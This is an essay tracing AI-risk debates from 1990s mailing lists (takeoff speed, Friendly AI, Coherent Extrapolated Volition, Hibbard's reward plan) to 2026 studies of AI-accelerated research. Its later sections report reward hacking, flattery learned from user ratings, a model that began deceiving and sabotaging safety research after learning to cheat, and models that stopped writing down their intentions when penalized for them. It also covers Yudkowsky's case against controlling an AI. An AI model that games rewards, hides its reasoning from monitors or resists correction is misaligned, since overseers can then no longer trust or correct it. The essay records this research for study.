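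LessWrong has also renamed the entry, which is now *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. The version last edited in April 2023 replaces the paperclips in its definition with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", which stops readers from imagining a factory. Further down, though, the machine still turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, in words taken from Bostrom's paper. The entry once stated flatly that human values don't emerge by themselves, but the editors changed this to say that they seem unlikely to. In a footnote, the editors allow that some form of moral realism might hold in practice, a view close to the one Yudkowsky held in 1998.

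## How fast machine intelligence would improve itself

A superintelligence with bad values would be more dangerous if it arrived suddenly, because people would have little time to notice the problem and correct it. I. J. Good had predicted an intelligence explosion but had not estimated how quickly machines would improve themselves. In September 1998, members of the Extropians list argued about this for two weeks.

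Robin Hanson organized the debate. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one topic for long. He therefore invited 34 people, including Good, Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, to comment on Vernor Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone on the list could join in from 6 to 20 September.

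### A billion years or a few

Vinge based his argument on evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tests each variation in the real world. Humans can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations faster still, producing another jump in the pace of progress as large as the one that separated humans from other animals.

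Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, objected to Vinge's timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might achieve almost anything given a billion years to improve their technology, but Vinge thought comparable changes likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he expected within decades. Hanson took him to be claiming that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. If progress is measured by growth in world economic output, history doesn't fit that claim well. Growth sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, then hardly sped up at all over the last century as computers became far faster.

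Hal Finney defended Vinge the same day. He suggested that computers below some threshold of power are too weak to contribute much to research, which might explain why the faster processors of the past century had had little effect. He added that if the world's total computing power kept growing at its usual rate, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and go on to exceed it thousands, millions and then billions of times over. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he thought, they might increase the world's ability to solve problems by a similar factor.

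Hanson replied that even if all this were true, growth led by computers might mean a doubling about every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

Hanson's figure, a doubling every two years, would be very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year takes about twenty years to double, ten times as long. Something that doubles every two years grows by only 3% in a month and 41% in a year, but it reaches 32 times its original size in ten years and about a thousand times in twenty. In a hard takeoff, machine intelligence would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a very short time. If "vastly" means a thousandfold, that requires ten doublings. A machine would have to double its abilities every five weeks to get there in a year, or every three days to get there in four weeks. Under Hanson's figure, a government would have years to respond to what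 it saw.

Finney had also wondered whether economic growth was the right measure, since laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that growth had long been limited by how fast society could absorb change.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Hanson found the most coherent argument for explosive growth in an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the essay, researchers double the speed of computers every two years until computers as intelligent as humans take over the research. The machines need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

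2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the computing power is infinite, at least on paper.

Let y be the amount of computing power and y′ the rate at which it grows. With Hanson's steady doubling, y′ = ky for some constant k, and y never becomes infinite. If the doubling time instead halves whenever y doubles, then y′ = ky², and y becomes infinite on a definite date. Physical limits would stop a real machine's growth well before then, though perhaps only after it had changed the world.

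Hanson tested the second equation against the past. The human population had tripled since 1930, but computer hardware had not started doubling three times as fast. He also doubted that engineers would halve the doubling time if their number doubled next year. Damien Sullivan, another member, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This feedback had produced ordinary exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

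Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the story only as an illustration, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. Given as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a machine with transhuman scientific abilities running within five years, and the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. The range depended on how fast machines could build new hardware, which he admitted he understood only as an amateur. He wrote that he expected the Singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He never received the resources he described, so the claim went untested.

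### A few big insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky expected sudden progress partly because he saw the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if half a dozen insights had produced most of the progress, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood them would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that AI must depend on many small insights that take years to accumulate.

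Hanson also cited one of Yudkowsky's own examples, EURISKO, against him. This program, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded from this work that researchers had already found most of the large gains, and had moved on to Cyc, a huge collection of small pieces of common-sense knowledge.

Yudkowsky wrote most of the page in reply. He described EURISKO and four other advances in one sentence each and general relativity in two, though he said relativity still took years to understand. He concluded that relativity was one very complex insight, and that needing years of study did not make it many small ones. He also thought Lenat was wrong, because Cyc had failed to meet its major goals.

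One of the five sentences describes neural networks as a way to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly, and engineers do build AI this way today. But nobody could have built a modern language model from that sentence in 1998, because it also took far more computing power and data, and a long series of smaller technical discoveries. The outcome fits Hanson's account better, although the big insight mattered a great deal.

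John Clark asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson said he would first need to hear why the rate would increase. Clark's question separates the size of the insights from the speed of progress, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had tied together. Progress through small insights would be slow only if the researchers looking for them were slow.

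They also disagreed about history. Hanson accepted that humans had made breakthroughs in the past, but thought these had raised the rate of growth without causing a sudden leap in the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He thought growth might well speed up again, but saw little support in this history for "AI gods in a few weeks".

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because humans had never redesigned their own brains. Evolution made people more intelligent, and their intelligence improved their culture and increased their numbers, but it did not increase itself. An AI that rewrote its own program would be the first mind to improve its own ability to make improvements. He expressed this as y′ = P(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. He said he would bet everything he owned that no AI would follow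 this equation, which he used only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies. He based his forecast on a mental model of the AI he was designing.

On 17 September Hanson asked which growth processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and listed candidates including cities, corporations, scientific progress and computer programs that learn. If Yudkowsky accepted none of them, Hanson wanted to know where the theory came from and what evidence could support it. Yudkowsky protested that he was not alone, since Hans Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler also expected a fast rise, but that didn't answer the question. He had found a real difference between self-improving AI and everything on Hanson's list, but nobody else could check a forecast that came from his private model of a machine he had not built.

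### Vinge's odds and Hanson's surrender

Vinge joined in on 16 September. He reduced his position to two claims: a few more years of technical progress could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He didn't insist on a speed. If he were betting, which he called really foolish, he would rank the possibilities in this order:

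1. A very hard takeoff, in a system spread over many small linked computers.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which technology enhances human minds, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a kind of global organism.

Vinge's first two choices are close to opposites. He ranked a hard takeoff as the most likely outcome but gave no percentages, so his ranking doesn't show whether he thought its probability was above 50%.

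Hanson gave up the same day. He had chosen Vinge's version because "lots of people see big fast change coming" but few agreed on what the change was or why they expected it, so every discussion split into a list of possibilities. Now Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that there would be big changes once superhumans existed. His dramatic opinions about timing were not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them.

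Yudkowsky made much the same point in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity reveals itself to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and several others, and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". The parody also fit Hanson, who measured progress by world economic output, while Yudkowsky cared about how intelligent a single machine could become. A machine could in principle become vastly superhuman before the growth statistics changed much, and then both forecasts would be right.

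### From one slow machine to the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in October 2000 with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI at Webmind. According to Yudkowsky, Goertzel expected a benevolent transhuman AI to grow more intelligent slowly, while still working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise (a hard takeoff) was more likely or, failing that, to get him to agree to "overdesign" for one. The argument for overdesign was better than any he had made about speed in 1998, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a hard takeoff will happen. Someone who gives it a one in ten chance may still want an AI to be safe if it does. Safeguards take time and money, though, so the likelihood of a hard takeoff still matters.

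Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that is seeking investors. It claims that its tools improve one another so quickly that, after a period of secret work, it could undercut other firms and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains.

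By then Hanson no longer predicted slow growth. In an article for IEEE Spectrum that June, he had suggested that intelligent machines might make the world economy double every week to every month. Even doubling monthly would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. But Hanson expected the whole economy to grow together, as firms bought and copied each other's improvements, while Yudkowsky thought a single project could leave everyone else behind. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where physicists added layers of uranium and graphite until each splitting atom split, on average, slightly more than one other, and the reaction became self-sustaining.

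The 2008 debate added the question of whether growth would be local or shared, which list members had mostly left aside in 1998. The answer affects who would be in control as much as how fast growth would be. If thousands of firms doubled their output every month, none of them would necessarily end up in charge, but a lone machine growing at the same rate might take control.

### AI research on AI in 2026

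Between August and October 2026, the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

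Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Another cause may also explain part of the speedup. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method like this is closer to one of Yudkowsky's big wins than to machines improving machines. METR agrees that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

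Research labor must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's abilities depend on better methods and on the computing power used to train it. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so that

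rate of new methods ∝ √(labor × computing for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, labor has to increase by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, because each discovery also makes the next one harder to find. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

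If Cotra's formula is right, Hanson was right about the engineers, because doubling their number would multiply the pace by only √2 and cut a two-year doubling time to seventeen months, not twelve. The formula also counts against Finney's hope that problem-solving would grow in proportion to computing power, because ten times the labor has produced only about twice the progress. But Finney's threshold looks right. Faster processors did little for growth for a century, and AI research sped up once programs could do a good part of it. AI can also speed up the search for small insights, which answers Clark's question.

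Yudkowsky's forecast of an hour to a year has been less accurate. AI already does much of the work of AI research, and so far this has produced about two years of progress in one. That is still more than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

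There is less evidence on whether one company will pull ahead. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, which might suggest that Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap, neither of which requires a widening lead. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

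A takeoff could still come later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about this. Erdil described a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems use a fixed stock of computers ever more efficiently and make about ten years of progress in six months, twenty times the normal pace. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20%, because the evidence was too weak for a higher estimate, and Kokotajlo put it above half. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate a lot after that.

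Erdil and Kokotajlo are in effect disagreeing about Yudkowsky's P(y), and one doubling of the pace of improvement can't settle it. A single step up to a faster rate would fit Hanson's history of growth. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate at the end of 2027, Hanson's pattern will have held for another year. If they are improving at eight or sixteen times the old rate by then, that would look much more like the sequence in Yudkowsky's essay.

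## Friendly AI and the dispute over learned values

An AI that can rewrite its own program can also change its goals, or stop anyone else from changing them. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky began designing a Friendly AI that would improve itself and stay benevolent even if its programmers had made mistakes.

Yudkowsky had planned a short addition to a longer paper, but after about eight months' work the draft was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. He sent it to the Extropians list on 18 April 2001. In the announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked members to check the list of common questions before sending comments, telling them, "The answer to your question IS here." In a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, *friendly ai now open for commentary*, he described the draft as moving the topic from pure speculation to "technical speculation". The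 finished version, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), came out on 15 June.

### Goals that the AI could doubt

An agent values a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means to something else. Getting into the car is a subgoal of driving to work. In Yudkowsky's design, a subgoal takes its value from whatever it leads to. If an outcome is worth 14.81 units and an action has an 83% chance of producing it, the action is worth 12.29. If evidence shows that the action doesn't work, it loses that value.

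Friendliness was to be the AI's only supergoal, and all its other goals were to serve that one. An AI running a city's traffic, for example, would want cars to keep moving because people want to arrive on time. If it valued moving traffic for its own sake, it might run over pedestrians to raise speeds.

Supergoals are harder to correct than subgoals. An AI that is certain of its supergoals will not let its programmers delete one, because it judges the change by the goals it already has, as Nick Bostrom had argued in 1999. Bostrom had concluded that fundamental values would last, but Yudkowsky treated this as a fault that designers had to avoid.

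His solution was to have the AI treat its supergoals as guesses. It would aim at whatever Friendliness really is and regard its current description as a hypothesis, which could be wrong in the way a map can be wrong about a territory. He called this "external reference semantics". What the programmers said would then count as evidence. In his example, an AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It believes that programmers seldom make mistakes and are more likely to comment on a bad action than a good one. It expects 100,000 such cases to turn out like this:

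| What the programmers say | Action is Friendly | Action is not Friendly | What the AI concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% sure it is Friendly |
| It is not Friendly | 9 | 9,000 | 99.90% sure it is not |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% sure it is Friendly |

One remark from a programmer can therefore overturn a strong opinion. The AI also has a reason to keep listening. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. The programmers could provide evidence that improves the description, so silencing them would be a mistake by the AI's own standards.

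Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proved a simple version of this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is unsure how much an action is worth to its owner. Call that value U. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[U], its average estimate. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the owner decide. An owner who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so asking is worth

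E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot expects its owner to make no mistakes, asking is never worse than the other two choices, though its advantage disappears once the robot is certain about U. A robot that expects its owner to make mistakes may do better without asking.

Yudkowsky's design has the same weak point. The AI believes the programmers because they have told it that they are reliable. He recognized that this reasoning was circular but thought it harmless as long as the programmers really were reliable. He also admitted that untrustworthy programmers would call themselves trustworthy too, so reassurance could not remove a doubt that the AI had for other reasons.

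Attaching probabilities to goals was not enough either. He illustrated this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and sees no reason to accept a correction. The programmer's next AI wants him to be satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A better design accepts the correction, but has already transformed the Midwest by then. The last AI remembers that it has been wrong before and that checking takes only a few seconds, so it asks what he meant.

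### Why "friendly" did not mean "controllable"

In January 2001 a member of the Extropians list wrote that any useful AI would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky answered that Martin Luther King and Gandhi were altruistic without being docile or controllable. He had already told the list not to worry about closing loopholes, because a successful design would produce an AI that didn't want to exploit them.

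*Creating Friendly AI* went further, saying that programmers who thought in terms of "controlling" the AI should lose their license. Yudkowsky argued that most safeguards would start to matter only after the AI had gone wrong, and that an AI that could edit itself would remove any feature it did not want. He did accept safeguards that the AI would agree to, such as a recorder that stored its thoughts in readable form where the AI could not alter them. When Anders Sandberg referred to "pre-programmed friendliness" that July, Yudkowsky objected to the word "pre-programmed". He wanted the AI to absorb the way people develop and correct their goals, not just one person's goals at one moment.

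He was right that kindness and obedience are separate. A perfectly obedient AI is dangerous if its owner is bad, and a disobedient one could be kind. King and Gandhi disobeyed too, but people could judge them by their public records, and neither man could have overpowered everyone else. Programmers who can't yet tell whether they have built a Friendly AI need some way to stop it. Yudkowsky's reply, that they have already lost once it stops wanting to be Friendly, is plausible for a superintelligence but not for a weaker system that people can still shut down.

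### Whose wishes count

The design still needed some idea of what Friendly behavior was. In September 2000 Yudkowsky had given the Extropians a working definition, under which the AI would not destroy or change any sentient being without permission and would try to fulfill legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences. He later called this volition-based Friendliness.

List members tested the idea of Friendly AI with cases in which people's wishes conflict. In March 2002 one asked about an AI that went against the wishes of most of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that if someone wanted to shoot him, he could dodge and the AI could stop the bullet, because his wishes about his own life took precedence over the gunman's. The next month Lee Corbin suggested that everyone would be better off uploaded. Yudkowsky called uploading people without their consent, instead of exterminating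 them, "friendly but not Friendly". Eugen Leitl took the exchange as proof that nobody agreed on what Friendliness was. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed they did. He said he needed to get only the structure right, and the AI would work out the content.

That June, on SL4, Anand asked what alternatives Yudkowsky had considered and how an entirely wrong model of Friendliness would affect the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he had once based his morality on life, truth and joy, but had come to see freedom as the central good, because people may legitimately disagree about the others. In his view, if someone says "I want to die," that person's opinion outweighs the value Yudkowsky puts on life. But he was now leaning slightly toward an AI that respected freedom and had moral views of its own, rather than one that valued only freedom.

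He thought it was more important that the result not depend on who the programmers were. Under his "Law of Programmer Symmetry", programmers were to use only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing another team use. The AI would start from its programmers' moral statements, trace them back to emotions all people share, such as altruism, and discard whatever was peculiar to the programmers. It might test the effect of replacing their level of altruism with a typical or maximal one, and see whether they recognized the result as an improvement.

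Anand asked for evidence that people share such a moral psychology. Yudkowsky pointed to an essay by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, which explains why members of a species nearly always share complex adaptations. This supports the claim that people have a common set of emotions, but people with the same emotions can still reach different moral conclusions. Choosing between typical and maximal altruism is also a moral judgment, for which the AI would need some standard. Yudkowsky was nevertheless "tentatively ready" to call his design "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI should be able to recognize any error he could imagine.

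### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced volition-based Friendliness with a new proposal for what the AI should do, which he posted on the SL4 wiki as "Collective Volition". He joked in *Update to Friendly AI theory* that if nobody objected before the Singularity, he would assume the whole species was happy for him to go ahead (Yudkowsky 2004). He soon renamed the proposal Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV).

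*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called that sense his volition. To find it, an AI would predict how Fred's wishes would change in several steps:

1. Fred knows more. If he knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.
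2. He thinks faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
3. He is more like the person he wishes he were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI doesn't count it as part of his volition.
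4. He grows up further alongside other people. The AI predicts how everyone's views would develop through contact with others, because nobody forms opinions alone in a padded cell.
5. The AI compares the results for all of humanity and acts where they agree. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a clear, strong wish held by 10% might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong in the prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are now. If spread and muddle were too great, a young AI was to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for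 reasons nobody alive could understand. He wrote that this is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

In June 2004 Yudkowsky explained on SL4 that the AI would treat its decisions as estimates of what an extrapolated humanity would decide. It would not have the goal of satisfying human desires, because it might then alter people to make them easier to satisfy.

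Yudkowsky argued against giving each person a separate volition. He said a collective system could choose to become an individual one, but separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules that divided them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind might never produce a human adult.

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky printed with the essay, worried that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was "a real possibility" but refused to write in a bill of rights. He expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He was willing to appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not edit the result. His refusal of a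 bill of rights was consistent with programmer symmetry, but it left a minority with little protection if the judge approved.

It is also unclear whether more knowledge reveals a person's wishes or replaces them. A later LessWrong post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. If the hunter had the scientist's education, he may care how the game ends, but it seems odd to say that he wanted to know all along. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures this problem but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide how much distance is too much.

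Yudkowsky insisted that CEV described what he wanted, not how to build it. In January 2005, *Technical definitions of FAI* divided Friendly AI into four problems. Three concerned how to state a goal precisely and prove that a self-improving AI would keep it. The fourth was "Intend something good", and CEV addressed only that one. He found arguments about CEV's results so distracting that he announced prices for them on SL4, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

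### Smiles and tiny faces

Bill Hibbard had proposed a simpler plan in a 2001 journal article. Machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more intelligent machines as basic emotions, so that those machines were rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. Hibbard described the result as "unconditional love for all humans". He also argued for government regulation in *SIAI critique*.

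List members already knew how a goal like this could fail. In September 2000 one recalled a science-fiction book in which robots ordered to make humans happy decide that life itself upsets people, so they kill everyone. In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that enormous numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness, and that the flaw would stay hidden until the AI was strong enough to replace people with them. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would build a model of what makes people happy over a lifetime, such as friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

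The dispute peaked in June 2006. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky had quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. The chapter also described a US Army neural network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It had supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. The tank story is probably a legend, but John Zech and colleagues reported a similar real case in 2018. Programs trained to find pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital the X-rays came from.

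Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, that any superintelligence could tell a smiley from a person, and that he had changed his plan. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the machine keep learning what happiness is, with agreement from humans as its reward, while a second process learned how to make people happy. He now rejected the idea of hard-wiring recognition of humans and their emotions. He asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had to fail at intelligence or at friendliness. If Yudkowsky needed an example, Hibbard wanted it to involve an AI that recognized emotions as well as any human and gave each dead person the lowest possible happiness score, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people.

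Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as someone intended. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later the AI meets two more human smiles and three smiley faces. "Smiling human" and "smile-shaped thing" both fit the training examples perfectly, but only the first excludes the smileys. The AI can see the difference between a smiley and a person, but nothing in the new pictures shows that the difference matters. He argued that once the AI can build smileys on a vast scale, human frowns will come too late to correct it.

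Hibbard answered three days later that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, which many different algorithms can solve. He also pointed out that people agree very widely about what a human is, and argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to sort things as they do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

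### What each of them got right

Yudkowsky was right about the central point, that an AI can know the difference between smileys and people and still have a goal that treats them alike. Hibbard himself had described reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means, and if the two are separate, excellent means don't guarantee good motives.

Hibbard was right that reinforcement learning is not a particular neural network and that Yudkowsky had chosen an outdated version of his plan. Yudkowsky explained that he wanted to quote a peer-reviewed journal, and offered to add a footnote about the change. The revised plan deals with the smileys as long as people can see what the AI is doing and disagree. Yudkowsky's better objection was that the same problem arises with agreement, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement too. Hibbard did not explain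 how to keep human judgment in charge once the AI could manufacture approval. But Yudkowsky had called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal" in 2003, and his examples showed only that training could leave a dangerous goal in place.

Yudkowsky was just as critical of his own earlier work. Four years after calling *Creating Friendly AI* structurally inescapable, he told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any particular positive proposal in it that he would still call correct. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) had thought its successor, CEV, was an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", though he believed it left several of his earlier criticisms unanswered.

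### How developers align models now

The method that made chatbots usable looks a good deal like Hibbard's revised plan. Paul Christiano and colleagues set it out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compare two pieces of a system's behavior and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each piece a score r, so that

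probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The system then learns to behave in ways that score well. As in Hibbard's 2004 paper, one process learns what people approve of and another learns how to get their approval.

It also fails in the way Yudkowsky predicted, though on a small scale. In an early test, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users too much, and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both systems had learned to win people's approval without doing what that approval was supposed to indicate. People noticed and corrected them, as Hibbard expected, but neither system had the power to prevent the correction.

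Developers also train models on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and AI judgments based on the list replace some of the human comparisons. Yudkowsky had ridiculed plans to give an AI ten commandments, arguing that such rules make sense only to someone who already has a human mind. Language models have weakened this objection because they learn from human writing how people normally understand such rules, although a model can understand a rule and still not follow it.

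In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic gives reasons for its principles and acknowledges that they may be mistaken, much as Yudkowsky did in *Creating Friendly AI*. But the constitution also gives high priority to not undermining human oversight, so Anthropic, unlike Yudkowsky, has not given up on control.

Researchers now call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. The OpenAI agents that coordinated their cheating in 2026 are an example. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the other bad behavior largely disappeared. What the model learned from a reward depended on how it interpreted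 the task, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about the smiles.

Hibbard also had a point in 2003 when he objected to controlling an AI's thoughts and argued that safety depended on its values. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they could catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning, much as Yudkowsky had hoped to do with his recorder. But when they penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped writing down its intentions.

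The evidence that the lists influenced this research is better for the worries behind it than for its methods. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses CEV and credits Yudkowsky, as one source of concern about systems whose objectives differ from ours. But they wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues on learning from human rankings. *The Off-Switch Game* has a more direct connection, because it cites a 2015 paper on correctable AI that Yudkowsky co-wrote. The only evidence that Hibbard's two-part design influenced this research is the resemblance between them.

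## Whether to slow down or regulate AI

A well-designed Friendly AI would protect nobody if a careless project finished first. Governments could try to prevent that by slowing or regulating AI development. Many list members were libertarians who disliked such intervention on principle, and Yudkowsky thought it would make a disaster more likely. He now wants an international treaty against superintelligence, enforced if necessary by bombing data centers.

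### Nuclear strikes on AI laboratories

In September 2000, Eugen Leitl told the Extropians list that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat from AI was convincing. He feared that someone would breed an AI by simulated evolution and lose control of it. Yudkowsky (2000) objected in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asking whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than people who understood enough to build an AI. Within an hour, Yudkowsky added that he had no choice but to trust the builders' competence, because coercion "only makes the situation worse". He wrote, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope."

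Leitl answered that a mistaken strike would kill some researchers who wouldn't listen, while a mistaken AI project might kill everyone within millions of light-years. Yudkowsky replied that a mistaken strike could doom the Earth too, because it could stop a Friendly AI that might have prevented "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything.

Hal Finney doubted that the danger was so clear. He pointed out that for Leitl to be right, the evolved AI would have to work, improve itself without hitting a bottleneck, want to wipe out humans, and succeed. Finney expected gradual progress, with companies selling each improvement and the public debating the dangers long before any machine was superhuman. He thought that if people became worried enough, "Turing Police" might enforce limits on research. Brian Atkins, a director of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute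 (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked whether the police would read every line of code that every hacker typed. Atkins also thought it extremely unlikely that the government would outlaw such software once it had a huge market.

Finney's and Brian Atkins's forecasts have both proved accurate. The public debate came first, and governments have not banned a profitable industry. Leitl expected the threat to become relevant in two to three decades, between 2020 and 2030.

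### A 60% risk against a 20% risk

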